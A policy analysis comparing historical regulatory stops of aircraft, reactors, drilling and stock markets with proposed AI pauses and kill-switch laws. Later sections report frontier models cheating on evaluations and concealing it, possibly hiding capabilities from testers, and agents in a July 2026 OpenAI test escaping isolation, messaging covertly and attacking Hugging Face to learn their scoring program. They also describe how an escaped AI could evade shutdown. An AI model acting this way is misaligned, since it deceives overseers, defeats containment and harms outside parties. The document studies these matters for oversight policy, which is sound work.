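|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe-stress orders, 1979 | Error in a design program, no deaths | 5 days after the NRC learned of it | Duquesne Light, a reactor owner | NRC orders to show cause | 5 of about 70 US reactors | Stresses recalculated, any excess corrected | 10 weeks to over 5 months |
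| DC-10, 1979 | Engine separated, 273 deaths | 12 days | Passengers' group, in court | Suspended type certificate | All 138 US aircraft; 274 worldwide | Repeated inspections, new stall warnings | 37 days in the US |
| Gene therapy, 2003 | Second leukaemia case in Paris | 25 days | Germany, four months earlier | Clinical holds | 30 trials, about 15% of the US total | FDA review of each trial | Varied by trial |
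| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Blowout, 11 deaths | 37 days | Interior Department | Suspension order | 33 wells in progress, all new deepwater wells | New well rules, containment equipment | 4½ months |
| Japan's reactors, 2011 | Fukushima meltdowns | Up to 14 months | Utilities, by not restarting | None for the whole fleet until 2013 | All 54 reactors | Review by a new regulator | Over 4 years for the first to pass |
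| Germany's reactors, 2011 | Fukushima meltdowns | 4 days | Chancellor and state premiers | State orders under the Atomic Energy Act | 8 of 17 reactors | None set | 3 months, then permanent |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures, no deaths | About 1 day after the second | Two Japanese airlines | FAA directive | All 50 aircraft | New battery enclosure | 14 weeks |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Accidents in government laboratories | A few months | White House | No new federal money | 21 projects | New review policy | 38 months |
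| 737 MAX, 2019 | Second crash, 346 deaths in all | 3 days | Ethiopian Airlines, then China's regulator | FAA emergency order | All 387 aircraft | None in the order; later, new software and training | 20 months |
| 737-9, 2024 | Door plug blew out, no deaths | Under 1 day | Alaska Airlines | FAA emergency directive | 171 aircraft | Approved inspection | 3 weeks |
| MD-11, 2025 | Engine separated, 15 deaths | 4 days | Boeing, UPS and FedEx | FAA emergency directive | All 57 in service | New bearing | 6 months |
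| A320 family, 2025 | Sudden descent, no deaths | 29 days | Airbus | European emergency directive | About 6,000 aircraft, over half the family | Earlier software or new hardware | A few days for most |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Report of a jailbreak | 1 day | Commerce Department | Export control letter | Two models from one developer | A licence; in practice, a new classifier | 18 days |

### Deaths are not the usual trigger

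Deaths caused by the stopped activity preceded only four of the 13 stops: the DC-10, deepwater drilling, the 737 MAX and the MD-11. The Fukushima accident led to two more stops, but most of its deaths came from the evacuation. Deaths did not make officials act faster. The FAA grounded the 737-9 within a day of an accident that killed nobody, while the Interior Department took 37 days to halt drilling after 11 men died.

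Visible failures trigger stops much more reliably. Before 11 of the 13 stops, something had caught fire, broken off, leaked or malfunctioned, or a patient had fallen ill. The pipe-stress orders are the clearest exception, since the NRC based them on a calculation. It could do so because the corrected loads exceeded its written limits for pipe stress, so the owners could not claim that the pipes met the standard, even if they argued that the danger was small. The Commerce Department acted on a report in June 2026, but it had no comparable limit for an AI model, and the two sides still disagree about whether the flaw was serious.

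### Who moves first

An operator or manufacturer stopped first in seven of the 13 cases. Most of these companies had alternatives, since an airline can fly other aircraft and a utility can burn gas. Companies with more at stake waited. The deepwater drillers stopped only when ordered to, Boeing defended the MAX until the morning of the American grounding, and Anthropic at first declined to withdraw Fable.

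In March 2019 several airlines also grounded the MAX before their own regulators did. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its remaining MAX aircraft on the day of the crash. Gol in Brazil and Aerolíneas Argentinas stopped flying theirs the next day, respectively two and five days before their countries' authorities acted. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was the last major regulator to ground it. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports that some 40 countries had barred the MAX before Canada did, a few hours ahead of the United States. Canada had been reluctant, and on the Tuesday after the crash its transport minister was still saying he would fly on one.

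The European regulator gave its lack of direct access to the crash investigation as one reason for grounding the aircraft, while the FAA gave its lack of data as the reason for waiting.

A regulator can act quickly to ground an aircraft it certified. European officials had certified the A320, and they ordered the repair on the day Airbus warned its customers. The FAA grounded the MD-11 the day after Boeing recommended doing so. Both manufacturers wanted the stop, which suggests that certifying regulators tend to act when the manufacturer does. There are exceptions, since the FAA suspended the DC-10's certificate against McDonnell Douglas's wishes.

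### Why some stops last for years

Most of the short stops had a remedy that someone could specify. Airlines reloaded old software on the A320s in hours and checked the 737-9's door plugs in three weeks. Japan's reactors and the MAX stayed idle much longer. In both cases the public had stopped trusting the people who approved the technology, so new reviewers examined much more than the original fault.

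Two cases fit this pattern badly. In 1979 the reactor owners knew on the first day exactly what they had to do, and they had a strong reason to hurry because they were paying for replacement power every day. Most still needed five months because there were so many pipes to recalculate. The 2014 funding pause lasted 38 months, although nobody had discredited the laboratories concerned. The work fell to officials, who had to write a policy and lost nothing by being late. So the length of a stop also depends on who has to do the work and whether they lose anything by delay.

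### Political leaders

Politicians sped up some groundings and shutdowns. Chancellor Merkel closed Germany's oldest reactors four days after the earthquake in Japan, and Prime Minister Kan got the Hamaoka plant shut down although he had no legal power to order it. President Trump announced the MAX grounding himself, while also calling Boeing an "incredible company", as Reints reported.

The legal basis has tended to be weaker for stops that political leaders started. A federal judge blocked the first drilling moratorium, a court in Hesse ruled the German orders unlawful, and lawyers doubted the legal basis of the letter to Anthropic. Orders from specialist regulators have held up better, although an American court ruled against the FAA's ban on foreign DC-10s.

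There is much less evidence that leaders delayed a stop. No document shows that Boeing's call to Trump delayed the MAX grounding. In 1979, Virginia's attorney general asked the NRC to treat the Surry reactors separately, without success. Politicians more visibly influenced how stops ended. Prime Minister Noda pressed local leaders to accept the restart at Ohi, and the governor of Niigata took almost two years to approve the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after the regulator lifted its ban.

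### The stops that did not happen

All 13 cases in the table were included because someone stopped an activity, so they can show how stops work but not how often regulators receive a serious warning and let the activity continue. The table also makes regulators look quick, because it measures their response from the event that finally led them to act. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, but 135 days after the first. It grounded the MD-11 four days after the Louisville crash, although Boeing had written to operators about broken bearings 14 years earlier.

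Two cases in which regulators chose not to order a stop offer a partial comparison. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on a change to the flight manual, and another 157 people died in a second crash. After Fukushima, the NRC let every American reactor run while its owner bought new pumps and generators, and no similar accident has followed. The second decision looks better so far, but severe floods and earthquakes are rare enough that a good record over 15 years proves little. The evidence also differed, because the FAA was dealing with a fault in the aircraft it allowed to fly, whereas the NRC had seen a disaster at a foreign plant and judged a similar sequence of events unlikely in the United States.

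Regulators also missed chances to act after the DC-10's cargo door failed in 1972 and a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977. Both cases are well known largely because a disaster followed. Inquiries are rare when a regulator ignores a warning and nothing happens, so the well-known failures to order a stop probably had worse consequences than the typical one.

A fair test would start with warnings instead of accidents. Researchers could take every fault that the FAA's review boards considered over ten years, record each decision, and count the accidents that followed. In 2023 the FAA agreed to document how it decides on groundings, and such records would make the study much easier.

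### Triggers fixed in advance

In all 13 cases, people had to decide whether to stop, usually with incomplete evidence and under pressure from interested parties. Stock exchanges have tried to automate that decision with market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all shares when prices have fallen by a set percentage. American exchanges introduced the first in 1988, after the market lost 22.6 per cent in a day. A presidential task force had argued that a severe panic shuts markets down anyway, through chaos and system failures, so it was better to plan the closure.

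Under the present rules, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with the previous day's close every second. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

The exchanges have repeatedly corrected these thresholds, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They first set them in points of the Dow Jones index, so each threshold became a smaller percentage fall as share prices rose. When the breaker first tripped, in October 1997, prices were down only 4.5 per cent, which had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. The market reopened, fell to the second threshold within half an hour and closed for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per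 cent. In May 2010 the market fell about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes without setting off a halt, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7 per cent threshold stopped trading four times in ten days. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, before most of the companies in the index had traded. Prices fell further after each halt, but the fall never reached 13 per cent. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices became steadier soon after trading resumed. But the group, made up of the exchanges and their industry advisers, was judging its own rule, and prices might have steadied without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a statistical comparison to isolate the effect of the halts. Its results are mixed,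 with volatility rising just after reopening but buyers coming back for the shares that had fallen most.

China's stock market circuit breaker operated for only four days in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent. It closed the market early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted only 13 minutes. Regulators suspended it that night, making it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). BOFIT (2016) reported that the securities regulator admitted the mechanism had amplified the volatility it was meant to reduce.

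Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 4 per cent and trading will halt at 5. Investors who may need cash know they could soon be unable to sell, so they sell now and accept a lower price. Their sales push the market closer to the threshold, which gives other investors a stronger reason to sell.

The Chinese data support this explanation. Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations of individual trades and found that shares tended to fall further as the market neared a threshold. The effect was stronger before the day-long halt than before the 15-minute one. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, also found a magnet effect, but both studies rely on the same two days of trading.

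The evidence from the United States conflicts. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a breaker, then tested the model's predictions on trading in S&P 500 futures, contracts on the future level of the index. As predicted, volatility rose faster and faster and trading increased as prices neared a threshold. But volatility rises in any steep fall, and the index had come within one percentage point of the 7 per cent threshold on only five days, all in March 2020. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, reports instead that traders became less aggressive just before trading stopped on the four days with halts. The working group also pointed out that on 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back,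 although one day is weak evidence.

Together, the studies suggest that a magnet effect is likely when the threshold lies within the range of ordinary price swings and the halt is long. China's breaker had both faults, and its thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so a market that reopened after the first halt was already close to triggering the second. A well-designed breaker may have the reverse effect. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) presents a model in which such a breaker prevents investors from selling merely because they fear that others will.

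A threshold that suits one period may not suit the next. South Korea halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index falls 8 per cent. The rule dates from 2000, and by mid-July 2026 seven of its 13 uses had come that year, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). Analysts partly blamed new funds that multiply the daily movements of two big chipmakers' shares. The rule halted trading for the tenth time that year on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

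Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the American study, told Vereckey (*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*) that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. That might prevent needless halts, but it would bring back the human judgement that a fixed trigger is meant to replace.

Automatic triggers suit stock markets because everyone can see the index and a mistaken halt lasts only 15 minutes. Few of the dangers in the table can be measured so easily. In March 2019 an FAA engineer tried to measure the MAX against the agency's risk guideline but could not finish without better flight data. Deadlines are easier to enforce than risk thresholds. Several Japanese reactors had to shut down because they missed the deadline for anti-terrorism facilities, and no one had to decide how dangerous each reactor was.

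A fixed trigger also gives operators a reason to influence the measurement. An investor who fears a halt can only trade early, because the exchanges calculate the index from public prices. By contrast, Chubu Electric supplied the earthquake calculations that its own restart depended on, and its employees chose the data that suited them.

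## Which features carry over to AI

A grounding stops one type of aircraft while airlines keep flying the others. A pause of all frontier developers would leave customers no rival to switch to, so its closest precedents are the drilling moratorium and Japan's reactor shutdown. In the stops that worked most smoothly, the products shared a defect, officials could see evidence of it, and someone could specify and test a repair. Customers also had substitutes, foreign authorities went along, and operators had a simple way to stop. Whether AI meets these conditions depends partly on which activity officials want to stop.

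### Release, internal use and training

| Order | What stops | What continues | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw existing models | Customers' use | Training and the developer's own use | Japan's reactor shutdown |
| Block new releases | New models reaching customers | Existing products, internal use, training | The NRC's licence pause after Three Mile Island |
| Restrict internal use | Staff and AI agents working with a new model | Existing products | An FDA hold on a trial |
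| Pause training | Work on new models | Use of every existing model | The drilling moratorium, which let producing wells run |

Withdrawing a model is easy if it runs only on the developer's computers. Anthropic cut off all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the June directive, and any customer could see that it had complied. Internal use is much harder to observe. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. Perez recounts that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments, but continued to develop it. Outsiders had no comparable way to check that pause.

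Training a frontier model takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but an inspector cannot tell from outside what the chips are computing. A training pause also does not make existing models less dangerous.

None of these orders works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Officials can make the developer remove its download and stop issuing updates, and they can order domestic companies to stop hosting the model. They cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, including those that users have retrained or stripped of safeguards. Groundings are easier to enforce because aircraft depend on airports and spare parts, while anyone with enough computing power can run a copied model. The better comparison is gene therapy, where a hold protects only patients whom doctors have not yet treated. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails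 for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. It also notes that Chinese developers are increasingly publishing their models' weights.

### Do frontier models share a defect?

Aircraft of one type share a design, but frontier developers train separate models and add their own safeguards. A flaw in one company's filter is therefore weak evidence that the others have it. An American agency that paused all the developers would have to name a hazard they share, as the judge in the Hornbeck case required of the government for its drilling moratorium.

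A regulator might find a shared flaw in how developers train their models. Perez cites Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. If common training methods cause this, the closest parallel is the pipe-stress error that several reactors shared in 1979. But a shared tendency to cheat on tests does not by itself show a shared danger to the public. The NRC also had a written limit for pipe stress, while no regulator has an equivalent for cheating.

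AI regulators would have one advantage over the NRC, in that they could give every developer's model the same test and learn within days, not months, whether a fault was widespread. They would need access to the models, which in the United States and Britain still depends on voluntary cooperation. The FAA and Japan's nuclear regulator also relied on companies for evidence, and this hurt both of them. A capable model may also hide what it can do from the people testing it, a difficulty those two regulators did not face.

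### Repairs, substitutes and foreign governments

Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service by training a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak, a repair that government researchers could test. It would be harder to fix a model found to be deceiving its supervisors. The developer could train the model until it behaved well in tests, but a model that had only learned to recognise tests would also pass. A pause until developers solve this problem would have no predictable end, and Japan's experience suggests it could last for years.

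Aviation offers two partial remedies. A developer can return customers to an earlier model, as airlines did with the A320's software, if that model lacks the fault. The developer can also contain a fault it cannot explain, as Boeing did with the 787's battery. OpenAI's safety framework uses isolation and restricted permissions to contain a misaligned model. This works only if the isolation holds, and it failed in one of OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

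Customers would have many substitutes if officials stopped one model, but few if they withdrew every frontier model at once. A training pause would disrupt customers less, because they would keep everything they already use and lose only future improvements. Developers and their investors would bear most of the early cost. Patients waiting for a drug that better models might have helped to find would also lose out, but nobody could identify them.

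Foreign support is the condition AI meets least well. Other countries' regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX because their own airlines flew it and their citizens were on board. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and neither government can order the other's companies to stop training. Other governments can keep foreign models out of their markets, which would reduce the developers' income but not directly stop their research.

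### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez measured this with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez settled their disagreements by a set procedure and judged the hardest cases personally. Removing incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system before the harm was complete.

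Of the 241 stops, companies made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 came from a cutoff built into the system. In 340 of the cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, which Perez classed as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

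The 80 per cent figure is probably too high for AI faults in general, because a fault that is stopped before it does any harm seldom appears in a catalogue of harms. The finding about legal authority is weaker still, because the two language models agreed in only about 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez set a rule that deepfakes and similar content counted as lacking legal authority. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correcting.

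Most of the incidents also have little to do with a frontier pause, since they involve things like fabricated videos and biased scoring. Among systems that act with little supervision, the pattern reversed, and 30 of the 35 cases with a missing element lacked the technical means to stop. That suggests a legal power alone would not be enough for AI agents, but only six of the 30 were software agents, and most were vehicles or robots.

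Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop in seven, from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only the EU's AI Act includes a binding power aimed at the general-purpose models on which other products are built. It lets the European Commission make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers release in Europe, and none of the seven gives an authority a specific power to halt a training run. A California bill would have required developers to be able to stop training as well as use, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

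### Why officials could not simply cut the power

An AI agent can run on one company's server, call a model on another's and act through accounts at several more. Perez lists six places to interrupt it: the model, its connections to tools, the agent's server, the model's servers, the chips and the electricity supply. Interrupting it at one of these may leave it running elsewhere, and stopping it does not undo the messages or payments it has already sent.

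*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. A power cut looks like the most dependable of the six responses the paper considers, but it is treated as the last, and the paper explains how each of the other five might fail. The system may conceal its activity, or hold passwords nobody knows about. Copies may be running on machines the developer does not control. The data centre's operator may refuse to act, and a court order takes time. Disconnecting the site from the internet means reaching many private companies, and the attempt fails if even one connection is missed.

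If the utility disconnects the site, backup power takes over. It kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to know which building to disconnect. In the paper's main example, a mid-sized company runs an agent on rented machines, and the agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending its owner false logs. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an escaped system could be in any of many fairly small sites.

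This is a strong argument against relying on the power grid to shut down a runaway system. It matters less if developers obey a pause, and operators in the earlier industries obeyed almost every binding stop. The same reasoning suggests that training would be easier to police than use, because fewer sites can train models and those sites are larger.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have applied in July 2026?

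In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Perez, drawing on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to be able to read but not change. They then reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the program scoring their test worked. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and disclosed it on 21 July.

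Two days after that, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. It would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order such steps after a "covered incident". A draft dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, sets these tests:

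| Test in the draft bill | The July incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power worth over $100 million went into the model | Frontier models generally cost this much | Probably |
| The company offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | True of OpenAI's products as a group, but not of an unreleased model taken alone | Open to dispute |
| The event happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | It began in a test and spread to another company's systems | Open to dispute |
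| At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or loss of control, concealment from monitors, or interference with a shutdown | No reported harm on that scale, but the agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended | Yes, through loss of control |

OpenAI and the government would have argued mainly over the exclusion for testing. OpenAI could have said that the agents were in a structured test throughout. The government would have had the better argument, because the draft bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have sided with OpenAI.

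If the bill had been in force, the secretary could therefore probably have issued an order, but only after the attack. The order must go to "the covered entity at issue", and for four days nobody knew which company that was. OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report the incident, so the government might not have heard about it until 19 days after the attack. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion long before then. An order could still have made OpenAI shut down the models while investigators worked, much as the FAA grounded the MD-11 before anyone knew why its engine had come off.

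Only OpenAI would have been subject to the order. Hugging Face was the victim, and rival developers had no part in the incident, even if their agents might have done the same. To pause all frontier developers under this bill, the secretary would need a separate incident at each one. The draft also does not mention training. An order to stop a model from producing output would interrupt some training, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks, but it would not clearly cover other training.

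A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A developer earning more than that from a model might find it cheaper to pay, unless a court also ordered it to comply. The draft, like the FAA's order grounding the MAX, sets no conditions for restarting.

### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed an amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, that would let a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Sobel wrote it with the campaign group ControlAI, and eleven other MPs from several parties signed it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a breach of important computer networks and that the breach posed a catastrophic risk. Like the American bill,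 the amendment would allow a shutdown before anyone had died or lost money.

It is more practical than the American bill about what happens before and after a shutdown. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would explain each shutdown to Parliament within seven days. If officials intervened because an operator had not complied, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

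The amendment would not have covered the July incident any better than the American bill. It would apply only if the AI system at fault were available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which excludes a model that its developer is only testing. Closing a data centre would halt any training there, but a minister could do this only after a deployed system had caused an emergency.

The British government rejected an AI kill switch in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available or developers built it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That is a good reason to doubt that Britain could pause frontier development alone, but a weaker objection to an emergency shutdown power. If a system running in a British data centre attacked a British hospital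 or power company, the victim would benefit if someone could turn the system off.

Ministers have since concentrated on finding out what happened and responding to it. In October the AI minister, Narayan, promised a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause that would let officials inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. In November the MPs' committee still listed the lack of a power to halt deployment as a gap. The government may therefore soon be able to learn that a model is dangerous without being able to halt its deployment.

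### Should governments build the switch before an accident?

Supporters want the power and equipment to shut down AI in place before an emergency because there will be no time to create them during one. Congressman Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) on his website. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Tim Clement-Jones called a similar British proposal a "vital safety net" in the House of Lords. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused.

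The precedents support preparing in advance. The FAA could ground the MAX within hours of deciding to because Congress had given it emergency powers long before. Prime Minister Kan had no power to close Hamaoka, and the Interior Department had to rewrite its drilling order after a judge blocked it.

Critics worry that officials would use a kill switch against companies they dislike. Under the American draft bill, a company can ask the secretary who shut it down to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but it might lose its customers before the court ruled. The June directive weakens this objection because officials switched off Anthropic's models without any law written for the purpose, while the draft bill would at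 least have required an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. A narrow statute could reduce the risk of abuse if Congress also barred officials from ordering shutdowns outside it.

A shutdown system can also become a target. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of an industrial plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia, and the controllers shut the plant down. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator renews their permission. Anyone who stole the keys to such a system could disable many data centres at once, and a fault in it could do the same. The American bill carries less of this risk, because each developer would operate its own switch.

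Shutting a system down can cause harm even when nobody abuses the power to do it. In 2013 firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, which had been keeping the air brakes charged. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. A hospital or electricity network that depends on an AI model may need time to switch to something else. A regulator should therefore find out who depends on a model before ordering it shut down.

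Finally, opponents fear that a pause would let China take the lead. The danger is real for a long American pause on training, since Chinese models may be only months behind. It is much smaller for an order that withdraws one model for two weeks while the developer keeps training others. Anthropic's safety policy reflects the same concern, since the company promises to delay development in only two of the three competitive situations the policy describes.

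### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Chips, money and research ideas would keep accumulating during a training pause, and developers could use them all when it ended. Critics argue that this would cause a sudden jump in capability, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. Other technologies provide some evidence for this.

American television grew rapidly after a comparable halt. In 1948 the federal regulator stopped licensing new stations while it worked out how to prevent interference. It expected the freeze to last about six months but kept it in place until April 1952. The country had 108 stations when the freeze ended and more than 350 by the beginning of 1954. Much of this growth came from a backlog, since about 300 applications had been waiting when the freeze began. Boeing also built up a stock of aircraft during the MAX grounding, because it kept producing them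 for most of 2019. More than 400 were waiting for delivery by the time the FAA let them fly.

Drilling and nuclear power show no such burst. Oil production in the Gulf of Mexico did not return to its 2009 level until 2016, although oil prices and the years it takes to develop a field also affected this. Japan has restarted only 15 of its 54 reactors. In both industries, companies had to meet new requirements one well or reactor at a time and could not begin much of the work until they had permission.

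A pause on AI releases would resemble the MAX grounding, because developers could keep training and then release several stronger models together. A training pause is harder to classify. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After a six-month pause, the first new run could be twice the size of the last one, just as it would have been without the pause. Developers would be close to their old path but probably somewhat below it, because researchers learn a great deal from training runs and would have missed six months of them.

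On these assumptions, the pause still delays each level of capability until it ends, but the first new model is a bigger step, and nobody has been able to learn from the models that would have come in between. That could be worse than no pause if developers and regulators spend the six months waiting, or much better if they use the time to improve their tests and security. A regulator could limit the first step by capping the size of the first training runs after a pause, much as the NRC began with low-power testing when it resumed licensing after Three Mile Island.
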